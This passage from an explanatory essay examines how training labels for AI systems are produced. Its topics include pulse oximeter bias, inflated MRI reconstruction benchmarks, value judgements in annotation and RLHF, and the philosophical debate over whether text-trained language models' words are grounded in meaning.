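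*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* objects that Sjoding and colleagues pooled devices from several manufacturers, so their result doesn't show which ones are at fault. This objection matters to a hospital choosing a device, but the overall pattern has appeared in other groups of patients. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the rates were 9.6% for Black children and 5.8% for white children. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists many studies that agree and one notable exception.

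Doctors could aim for a higher reading in Black patients (the review mentions a proposal to use 95% instead of 92%), but a fixed adjustment corrects only a constant error. In *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans, readings for Black patients were also less consistent, so an earlier comparison with a blood sample gave less assurance about later readings.

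The studies also have measurement problems. Most of them compare patients by recorded race, which is a rough proxy for skin colour. The reference exists only for patients whose doctors ordered an arterial sample, usually because the patients were very ill, so this is another case of selective labels. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, which combines the available studies, concludes that occult hypoxemia is likely more common in Black patients, but that the evidence is insufficient for firm conclusions about whether the resulting harm differs by race.

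A sensor's errors can also affect labels based on its readings. Doctors often diagnose sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep, by counting episodes in which an oximeter shows a drop in oxygen. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports on a study that identified the episodes from airflow instead. The oxygen rule picked up roughly 20% fewer of these episodes in Black participants than in white ones. Part of this gap might come from real differences in how far oxygen fell, but a model trained on diagnoses made with this rule would learn the gap whatever its cause.

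Regulators have responded slowly. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin. It warned the public about the problem in 2021. Its outside advisers later met twice, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA issues draft guidance on ensuring pulse oximeter accuracy across skin tones*. In January 2025, the agency proposed tests on at least 150 people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, Healthcare Dive reported. Manufacturers would measure skin colour directly, with a colour scale and an optical measurement.

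These recommendations are not binding, and the FDA still describes them as a draft. Manufacturers often seem to have ignored the 2013 version. According to Sleep Review, researchers at Johns Hopkins found that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour. Some manufacturers may have run the tests without the summary mentioning them, but doctors can't tell which ones did.

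### Processing that nobody mentions

Software may change the data between the sensor and the dataset. An MRI scanner, for example, measures how strongly various patterns, from coarse to fine, are present in the body, and software calculates the image from these measurements. Because scans are slow, researchers train models to reconstruct the image from some of the measurements. To test such a model, they take a complete set, hide most of it, and compare the model's image with the one calculated from the full set.

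Many public collections contain only finished images, so researchers who use them work backwards from the images to simulate the scanner's measurements. In 2022, Shimron and colleagues showed why this can go wrong. If a scanner made 256 × 256 measurements and its software surrounded them with zeros to produce a 512 × 512 image, working backwards gives a 512 × 512 grid in which three quarters of the values are those added zeros. A test that keeps only the central quarter of the grid therefore keeps every real measurement, although it appears to hide 75% of the data.

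Researchers usually spread their sample more widely than this, though still with more points near the centre, so the real effect is smaller but in the same direction. Image compression also makes the task easier by removing fine detail that is hard to reconstruct. Shimron and colleagues tested three established methods, and in some cases the measured error fell by 25% to 48% just because the data had been processed more. This mechanism explains the 47% drop on new scans that Högberg and colleagues cite.

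The finished images may be good for a doctor examining a knee or a brain, but they are a bad reference for testing reconstruction because the processing has already made the task easier.

### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Pierson and colleagues (2021) replaced expert labels with patients' own reports of pain. Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain on average than other patients, even when radiologists judge their knees equally damaged. The additional pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the radiologists' scale may omit a cause inside the knee. The scale dates from 1957 and was developed in British populations.

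To test this, Pierson and colleagues used X-rays and questionnaires from a study of several thousand American patients. They trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee. They did not give the network the radiologists' grades or the patient's race. Stress could affect its predictions only if it was somehow visible in the X-ray. The researchers then checked how much of the racial gap in pain remained among patients with the same grade, and among patients with the same prediction.

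The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's predictions for 43%. If Black patients' pain scores were 10 points worse on average, the gap would be 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and 5.7 points among patients with the same prediction. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. The network's predictions accounted for less of the gap when the researchers trained it on a less diverse group.

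This is the best evidence so far that people's experience can be a better training target than expert opinion. A model trained on the radiologists' grades would have missed whatever they missed. The grades also influence who gets a knee replacement, so the omission could affect treatment.

This result doesn't show that the network found damage that causes the pain. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues showed that neural networks can identify a patient's race from X-rays, even though radiologists can't. Some of the 43% could therefore come from features that are more common in Black patients but aren't joint damage. More than half of the gap remained unexplained, and the predictions accounted for less than a fifth of the overall variation in pain. The study also didn't test whether patients with high predicted pain do better after surgery, which a surgeon would need to know.

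The network learned from human labels as usual, but the labels came from patients, who reported their own knee pain on a questionnaire. This works for pain because the patient is the best authority on it. A patient's report would be a poor label for an early tumour, which usually doesn't hurt.

### Can anyone observe without prior concepts?

Philosophers in the 1950s argued that human observation also depends on what the observer already knows. Norwood Russell Hanson called observation "theory-laden", and in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) he imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho believed that the sun moves around the earth, and Kepler believed that the earth moves around the sun. Their eyes receive the same light, but Tycho sees the sun rise while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from it.

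In 1956 Wilfrid Sellars criticised the related idea that the senses provide knowledge which needs no prior learning, calling it "the myth of the given". In one of his examples, a tie shop installs electric lights, and an assistant calls a blue tie green. The assistant has to learn that colours look different under the lamps. Even a simple report like "this is green" requires some knowledge of when things look the colour they are. Similarly, an oximeter reading of 94% is good evidence about a patient's blood only if somebody knows what the device responds to and when it goes wrong.

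These arguments count against the hope that sensors will give an AI system facts free of human assumptions. People still choose the sensor, its calibration and the categories for its results, as with the types of terrain on Mars. But it doesn't follow that observers find whatever they expect. The shop assistant, for example, could find out that the tie was blue by taking it outside.

Scientists similarly check one instrument against another. In the 1840s, the physicist Victor Regnault wanted to know which thermometers to trust at high temperatures, but he had no perfect thermometer to compare them with. Instead, he checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass did not, while air thermometers agreed much better, so Regnault preferred air. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that when two microscopes that work on different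 physical principles show the same small dots in a blood cell, it would be a strange coincidence for both to have produced them by mistake.

Agreement between instruments is much less reassuring when they are likely to have the same error. Two oximeters calibrated mostly on light-skinned volunteers could both read 94% for a dark-skinned patient whose true oxygen level is 87%. An arterial blood sample can reveal the error because measuring it doesn't involve shining light through the skin.

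## Where do value judgements enter labelling?

A blood sample can correct an oximeter's reading, but it can't show how low the oxygen level must be before a patient's record should say "hypoxemia". Sjoding and colleagues set the threshold at 88%. Where to set it depends partly on a value judgement, meaning a judgement about what is good, acceptable or important. Here the judgement is how bad it is to leave a sick patient untreated, compared with giving oxygen to someone who doesn't need it.

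Labelling involves several value judgements. Suppose a newspaper wants a program that hides toxic comments on its website. It has to decide whether the program should predict which comments readers report, which ones drive readers away, or which ones break the house rules. It also has to choose the categories, and a list with only "toxic" and "fine" puts a death threat in the same category as a rude joke. The newspaper then decides who labels the comments and how many of five annotators have to object before a comment counts as toxic. Finally, it has to decide whether it would rather hide a harmless comment or publish a cruel one.

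Choosing what to predict can have large effects, as when hospital software predicted cost instead of illness, but few people deny that values belong in that choice. As Hoyningen-Huene (2023) explains in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk*, even the ideal of value-free science allows non-scientific values to influence which topics scientists study and forbids them only in the assessment of evidence. A defender of the ideal could therefore say that the newspaper chooses the question and the annotators just report the facts.

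### How sure is sure enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner attacked this division of labour in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. We should demand more evidence for the claim about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

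An annotator who has to label a scan "malignant" or "benign" faces the same problem. Let p be the probability that the scan shows a cancer. The label "benign" has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and the label "malignant" has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. "Malignant" is therefore the better label when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

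If missing a cancer and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for labelling a scan "malignant" is a probability of 0.5. If a miss is nine times worse, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. A scan with a 0.3 probability of malignancy is "benign" at the higher threshold and "malignant" at the lower one. Two annotators could therefore agree about what the scan shows and still label it differently because they disagree about how bad a miss is.

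In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research, including how scientists describe their evidence. In one example, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of the chemical dioxin and disagreed about which showed tumours. Dioxin looks more dangerous when pathologists count the borderline slides as tumours than when they don't. The consequences of a mistake therefore matter when pathologists classify the slides, before anyone has calculated a result.

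Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and let other people decide what to do. This is good advice for labelling because a clinic can apply its own threshold to a probability of 0.3, which it can't do if the label is just "malignant". Keeping each annotator's answer helps for the same reason.

Without the probabilities, people may also be cautious twice by accident. Suppose annotators label a scan "malignant" whenever they estimate that the chance of cancer is above 10%. For scans with a true chance of 8%, suppose their estimates exceed 10% a fifth of the time, so a fifth of these scans are labelled "malignant". A model trained on these labels will give such scans a 20% chance of being malignant. A hospital with its own 10% threshold will then order biopsies for these patients, although their true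 chance of cancer is below the threshold that both the annotators and the hospital wanted.

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, and so has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough. This doesn't seem to follow, since people can be 30% confident of something without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence.

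Jeffrey's advice has more serious practical limits. Somebody eventually has to act on the probability. If it comes from a program, that program probably learned from yes-or-no labels, such as pathologists' verdicts on borderline slides, so the annotators' thresholds have already affected the probability. The advice also works less well for toxicity than for cancer, because "30% toxic" is as ambiguous as a split among annotators. It could mean that the comment is only mildly unpleasant.

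### Words that describe and evaluate

Philosophers call words such as "cruel" and "brave" thick because they both describe and evaluate. "Toxic" and "aggressive" are similar. Someone who calls a comment toxic describes its content and criticises it. The evaluation can change with context, so "aggressive" is a complaint about a neighbour's dog but can be praise for a chess player.

A developer can't remove value judgements from toxicity labelling by telling annotators to look for swearwords, as two posts from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) show. In one, somebody swears while complaining about mosquito bites. In the other, somebody says politely that they don't like Black doctors. Annotators following the swearword rule would label the first post toxic and the second fine, which is the reverse of what most people want from a toxicity filter. A longer list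 of features would work better, but whoever wrote it would need a sense of what is hurtful to know what to include.

Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a word like "toxic" can be separated. John McDowell argued that people who didn't grasp the evaluation behind such a word couldn't predict how others would apply it to new cases. R. M. Hare thought that anyone could learn the descriptive part separately. A program that predicts toxicity labels without making the evaluation itself is some evidence for Hare, although it learned from people who did make it. Even if Hare is right, annotators will normally use both parts of the word, so their labels include their evaluations.

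### Is the feature there, or is the rule broken?

Isaac Levi, another critic of Rudner, argued that deciding what to believe differs from deciding how to act, and that only decisions about action need ethical values. People do seem to treat the two differently. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple codes and tested whether people applied them the same way when asked about the facts as when asked about violations.

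| Setting | What the code prohibits |
|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirts |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; an aggressive appearance |
| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

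The researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each setting. Twenty people looked at each item without seeing the code and said whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted a violation whenever a person found at least one feature. Another 20 people saw the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Since each code prohibits exactly those three features, the two methods should give the same result.

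In all four settings, labels from people who were only looking for features produced more violations than the other group's labels. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' labels differed significantly for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. For meals where people often disagreed about the features, the figure was 63%.

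Some of this gap could come from errors adding up across features. A person who wrongly reports each of three features 5% of the time will find a violation in 14% of harmless items. But people who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so this can't be the whole explanation. Balagopalan and colleagues found that the gap remained when they told the people looking for features what the setting was, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Asking people to judge the violation before or after the features made no significant difference, nor did asking about "compliance" instead of "violation".

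Their suggested explanation resembles Rudner's argument. A mistake about a feature only misdescribes a picture, but wrongly finding a violation might harm somebody. Suppose a person is 60% sure that a skirt counts as short. If both possible mistakes are equally bad, the person should say yes when more than 50% sure, so the answer is "short". If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the person should be more than about 67% sure before saying yes, so the answer is "no violation". This would produce the observed pattern, but the experiment did not measure how bad people thought each mistake was.

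Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on both kinds of label and tested them against people's direct judgements of violations. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate, and they wrongly reported more violations in all four settings. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when 20% to 40% noise was added to the training labels, or when 50% to 95% of the training data was removed. On the comments, training on direct judgements improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model, though these results varied a lot from run to run.

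Feature labels are cheap and often already available. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that developers routinely use them to train systems that enforce rules, but the researchers could find only a few examples because companies disclose so little about their labelling.

The harsher models aren't obviously wrong. A school could say that its code prohibits short skirts and that the lenient annotators failed to apply it. Balagopalan and colleagues test against the direct judgements because they want to automate the decisions people make, but they leave open whether people should establish the facts first. Their "factual" features also include obscene language and an aggressive appearance, which are partly evaluations. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how labelling changes when annotators must say whether a rule was broken than of a clean division between facts and values.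 Because the researchers selected items where a feature was arguably present, the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary collection of photographs or comments.

### Whose answers count?

Sap and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, and then asked about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts prejudiced against Black people as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). Differences in these beliefs statistically account for about a third of the variation in the ratings. People who wanted offensive speech to be unrestricted also saw less racism in the posts (−0.47), while people who thought hate speech was harmful saw more (0.53).

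Part of this result follows almost directly from what the scale measures, which includes whether people deny that racial inequality exists. People who deny it will naturally see less racism in a post. But whatever the reason for the disagreement, a gold label set by majority vote depends on how many people with each set of beliefs signed up to label.

Annotators' ratings differed less by race than by belief. Black annotators rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white annotators rated them 3.59. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in their ratings of posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. In a larger collection of 571 posts, conservative annotators rated posts in these dialects as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did.

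Sap and colleagues also compared people's ratings with the scores of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. For prejudiced posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference could be due to chance, and Sap and colleagues call the comparison a pilot study.

A detailed definition of toxicity would probably reduce the disagreement, since Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for personal opinions. But whoever wrote the definition would then be making the value judgement. Methods that estimate annotators' reliability don't avoid the problem either, because they tend to treat consistent minority views as mistakes.

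In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) make developers choose openly whose judgements count. They trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, based on that person's earlier ratings and demographic groups. A developer then specifies the make-up of a 12-person jury, such as six men and six women, or more Black jurors for comments about race. The program repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

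On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. The standard model was especially inaccurate for Black annotators, and their average prediction error fell further, from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The original dataset's labellers amounted to a jury that was 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members, and using these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

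The 14% shows that the choice of jury affects the verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better. A platform could also try different juries until it got the verdicts it wanted. A jury with a good mix of races and genders may still have a poor mix of opinions, since beliefs predicted ratings better than race did in Sap and colleagues' study. Still, if a platform publishes its jury's composition, outsiders can criticise the jury much more easily than they could criticise a majority vote among unknown annotators whom nobody chose for their views.

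### Whose preferences train a chatbot?

The same question arises when annotators choose between two chatbot answers. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 it described in 2022, with the help of 40 contractors. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases, and generally rejected applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

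Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They can stand in for the designers, as they did for InstructGPT. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have the authority to decide, as representatives of the public.

Each annotator role needs a different procedure. Screening annotators for agreement with the designers makes sense if they stand in for the designers, but if they represent the public, it removes people whose views differ from the designers'. Coyne adds that instructions often leave the role unclear. Annotators who are told to look for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers may not know whether to apply the company's policy, their community's standards or their own. A company might also advertise public input while keeping most of the control, so that it seems less responsible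 for the results than it is.

Many preference labels still come from very few people, sometimes the developer's own staff, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). The HH-RLHF dataset, for example, has about 169,000 comparisons from 115 people. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that French accounts for only 1.5% of another popular collection, and describes a French government project that has gathered several hundred thousand prompts and conversations in French.

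Recruiting more people isn't enough to capture their different values if they all have to choose between similar answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers that expressed different values, such as more secular or more traditional ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same questions in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

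For example, a user might write that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that mentions their faith, but they can't show this preference if all the candidate answers are secular. On average, only 15% of the models' sets of four answers included a traditional one. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to write four answers representing diverse values, this rose to 60%. Models trained on such varied sets could learn to favour traditional or secular answers, while training on the usual sets had little effect. However, a language model chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from training rather than what people would like.

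For a separate dataset, Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can study how much the respondents disagreed.

Even a good set of comparisons doesn't record why people chose an answer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries described the chatbot behaviour they wanted. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and every other value was below 25%. But some people who asked for truthfulness wanted the chatbot to cite sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. The percentages are approximate, because agreement between two people who classified the same descriptions was only 0.49 (kappa).

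For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to sensitive questions. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's views, because the language model had already learned from data about human preferences. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

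The participants also rated and wrote criteria for a good answer, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published as *CoVal*. The criteria sometimes conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the chatbot should avoid religious commentary, and another is that it should give the relevant Islamic context. The full dataset includes both, but a shorter version, limited to four compatible criteria per question, leaves them out. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often favours the dominant views.

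Yet the two versions predicted people's choices between new answers about equally well, a little over 60% of the time. This is a reason to be careful with average accuracy, because dropping a criterion that matters a great deal to a few people hardly changes the average.

Consultation also leaves the final decision with the company, a criticism that *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) makes of such projects in general. Alternatively, members of the public could choose the written principles that a model must follow. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people can debate written principles more easily than the unexplained choices of crowdworkers, but notes that the model would still answer everyone else according to the majority's principles.

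Other projects adapt the labels to each country. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used a survey of values to generate about 500,000 artificial preferences for 20 countries. In a blind test, people in India, Brazil and Japan found that models trained on these preferences represented their national values better. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), three bilingual annotators who have lived in a place judge whether each answer is safe by local laws and customs. This could prevent many ignorant mistakes. But in a country that criminalises homosexuality, annotators who followed the instructions might have to label helpful advice to a gay teenager "unsafe".

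### Which judgements can be defended?

A value judgement can be backed by reasons, and those reasons can be mistaken. A hospital can defend a threshold of 0.1 on the grounds that a missed cancer may kill the patient, while an unnecessary biopsy usually means some pain and a few anxious days. If biopsies turned out to cause more complications than doctors had thought, the hospital should raise the threshold.

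Other choices are arbitrary but useful. An apartment building that bans dogs over 20 kilograms could just as well have chosen 21, but a fixed limit lets tenants know in advance which dogs they can keep. Choices are worrying when they affect people but nobody made them deliberately. For example, labels can depend on the opinions of whoever accepted the labelling job that week. Rudner warned against making value decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", and thought objectivity required scientists to say precisely which value decisions they were making.

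Developers can find out which choices matter by changing them and retraining the model. If InstructGPT would have behaved the same with an agreement threshold of 65%, nobody needs to defend the choice of 75%. When a different jury changes 14% of the verdicts, the people affected deserve a reason for its composition. A platform might give women more jury seats for comments about women because they bear most of the harm. Others might reply that everyone who has to follow the rules should have an equal say in them. Evidence about which comments drive people away would help, but the platform would still have to decide how much losing those people's contributions matters compared with deleting other people's comments.

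## Do words need sensory experience to have meaning?

Good labels can train a model to output "cat" for every photograph of a cat, but they don't settle whether the model's word is about cats. Many people think it can't be unless the model has senses, and they may mean one of three things. Sensory input might improve performance, so that a model trained on pictures of oranges answers questions about them better than one trained only on text. It might be necessary for reference, so that without it the model's word "orange" isn't about oranges. Or it might be necessary for felt experience, such as knowing what an orange tastes like.

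Someone who has only read about durian, a notoriously smelly fruit, may know more about it than most people who have eaten it. When this person uses the word "durian", it clearly refers to the fruit, even though they don't know what it tastes like. Sensory experience could therefore be necessary for knowing how durian tastes without being necessary for knowing facts about it or referring to it.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

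Suppose you had to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary and nothing else. You would look up a word and find only more characters to look up. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, calls this a merry-go-round. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out the dictionary by drawing on that language and on knowledge of the world, as codebreakers have done with ancient scripts. Harnad thinks someone with no first language never could, even with access to everything written in Chinese.

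Harnad was arguing against the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. His dictionary example resembles John Searle's "Chinese room" argument of 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following such rules. Searle concludes that a computer following them wouldn't understand Chinese either. The answers mean something to someone who reads Chinese, just as the words in a book do. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could have a meaning that doesn't depend on a reader.

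Harnad's solution starts with the senses. The brain keeps something like a copy of the shape a horse casts on the retina. By comparing copies, a learner can judge how alike two animals look. But there are endless copies, and they shade into those of mules and donkeys, so to recognise a horse the learner also needs a detector for the features that distinguish horses from whatever people might confuse them with. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples paired with names, as the model in the cat-and-dog example does. The word "horse" is then the name for whatever sets off the detector.

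Other words can get their meaning from definitions made up of words that already have detectors. A learner who can recognise horses and stripes can identify a zebra at first sight from the definition "a horse with stripes". Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues (2016), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, mapped which words each definition uses and calculated that about 1% of a dictionary's words would be enough to define all the rest, often in several steps.

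Harnad doesn't claim that every word needs its own sensory experience. He also wrote in 1990 that a program that does its job without grounding doesn't need it, although robots and vision systems might perform better with it. Even if a machine could recognise and describe everything that people can, he thought there would be "no guarantee" that it had captured subjective meaning.

Language models have since trained on a large share of everything written in Chinese, and they answer questions in Chinese fluently. Harnad was asking what the answers mean, so their quality doesn't refute him. But he also treated certain blunders as symptoms of missing grounding. A program of the time might describe a scene well and then answer as if a phone no longer existed after someone hung up and left the room. Models trained only on text rarely make that mistake now, so it was a poor symptom of missing grounding.

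Machines can partly solve the version of the dictionary problem that Harnad considered difficult but not impossible. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2018), Conneau, Lample and colleagues represented each word in two languages as a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. They then rotated one language's vectors until their pattern lined up with the other's, without using a bilingual dictionary. The program's first choice of translation was right for about 82% of the English words tested when translating into Spanish, and about a third when translating into Chinese. This method connects Chinese words to English words rather than to the things they refer to, so it doesn't help a learner with no first language.

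### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020) applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. The argument has four steps:

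1. The meaning of a sentence is a link between the words and something outside language, in particular what the speaker intends to communicate.
2. A model trained only on text observes the words, but not the speakers' intentions or the things they talk about.
3. The words alone don't contain enough information to work out the link.
4. Such a model therefore can't learn meaning.

The octopus example is meant to support step 3. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to manage small talk but fail when an islander asks how to build a coconut catapult or fight off a bear with some sticks. They asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the bear question, and its replies didn't help.

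Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that newer models often give plausible answers to this sort of question, so they retell the story with an octopus whose replies never reveal it as an impostor. Bender and Koller could respond that their octopus had overheard only two people, while language models train on what millions of people have written about bears, ropes and coconuts. That's a fair point about the octopus, but they would be conceding that enough text contains the information that was supposed to be missing. This would leave them with the intuition that even perfect replies from the octopus would mean nothing.

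Researchers are split on this question. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-technology researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Meaning from other words, and from other people

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts, and reject the assumption that reference determines meaning. For example, nobody has ever seen a prime number, but you can learn nearly everything about the concept from its relations to "divide", "whole" and "two". A word can also have a meaning without referring to anything, as "unicorn" does. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we can find out whether a model has meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to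 each other, not from its training data.

Learning from text alone works less well for words such as "left". A learner can find out from text that left is the opposite of right, and that most people write with the right hand and have their heart slightly to the left. But if someone swapped "left" and "right" throughout the text, it would be just as consistent. The learner would need at least one example from outside the text to know which side is which.

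Another reply is that people often refer to things they have no contact with. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the example of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano in the 1970s. Most people who have heard of Peano know only that he discovered certain axioms about numbers. Richard Dedekind discovered them first, but people who say "Peano" still refer to Peano, because the name was passed down to them from people who knew him. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) extend this idea to language models, which learn from the writings of the same community and may inherit reference in much the same way.

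Harnad isn't persuaded. His *Language Writ Large* (2024), written as a dialogue with ChatGPT, says that ChatGPT doesn't understand and has no direct connection between words and things. It says ChatGPT's abilities depend on indirect grounding, meaning descriptions by people who have direct grounding.

Defenders of inherited reference accept that a text-only model's words connect to the world through people, but they think this is enough. The comparison with Peano is weaker here, because a person who borrows his name already has words like "man" and "Italy", some of which connect to things the person has seen and touched, whereas the model has borrowed all its words. Anyone who thinks a speaker must connect some words to the world directly will side with Harnad. Those who think it is enough for other people in the community to have made that connection will side with Mandelkern and Linzen.

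### Which kind of grounding matters?

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the debate suffers because researchers use "grounding" for five different things:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Images, sounds and movements represented in the same system |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other speaker means by "dog" |
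| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding escapes the circle of representations connected only to other representations. Linking the word "dog" to a mental image of a dog connects one representation to another and leaves open what makes the image an image of a dog, so they conclude that Harnad's sensory solution fails.

This seems a little unfair to Harnad, who wrote that an image on the retina no more means a horse than a photograph in a camera does. Harnad's detectors are connected to horses by cause and effect and by a history of interacting with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière's own conditions for reference are quite similar.

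Their first requirement is that the internal state carries information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Unlike smoke, a representation can be wrong, so they also require a history of selection in which the state survived because it carried that information. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because detecting edges was useful. When an optical illusion triggers them where there is no edge, they fail at what they were selected to do.

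Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text-trained models can meet the requirement about information because people write about a world that affects them. The models' connection to that world is indirect, but most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any either. The history of selection is harder to find, because the first stage of training rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether or not the text is true. If the training text gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model is rewarded for predicting "Sydney".

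They argue that later training on human preferences provides the missing selection. If the judges always choose the more accurate answer, this training strengthens the internal states that produced it, and those states then persist because they carry information about the world.

But judges can only choose the answer they believe is more accurate. If most of them think that the colour red enrages bulls, training will favour answers that repeat this myth. It is unclear whether the model's states then have the function of tracking bulls or of tracking the judges' beliefs about bulls. Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss general worries of this kind about what exactly a representation represents. It seems reasonable to say that the states track the world on topics where the judges are usually right, because the two functions mostly coincide there. The argument is much weaker on topics where the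 judges are often wrong.

Grindrod objected in 2024 that models are already impressive before this training, so it would be odd for such a minor stage to make the difference between meaning and no meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is doesn't determine whether its states represent things, since some very simple organisms have states that do.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that predicting text can sometimes be enough. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. Nanda and colleagues found that the model encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they changed this code for one square, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Keeping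 track of the board is the most efficient way to predict legal moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that ordinary text is much messier than a board game, so they expect this to happen only in limited areas.

### Does a camera or a robot body help?

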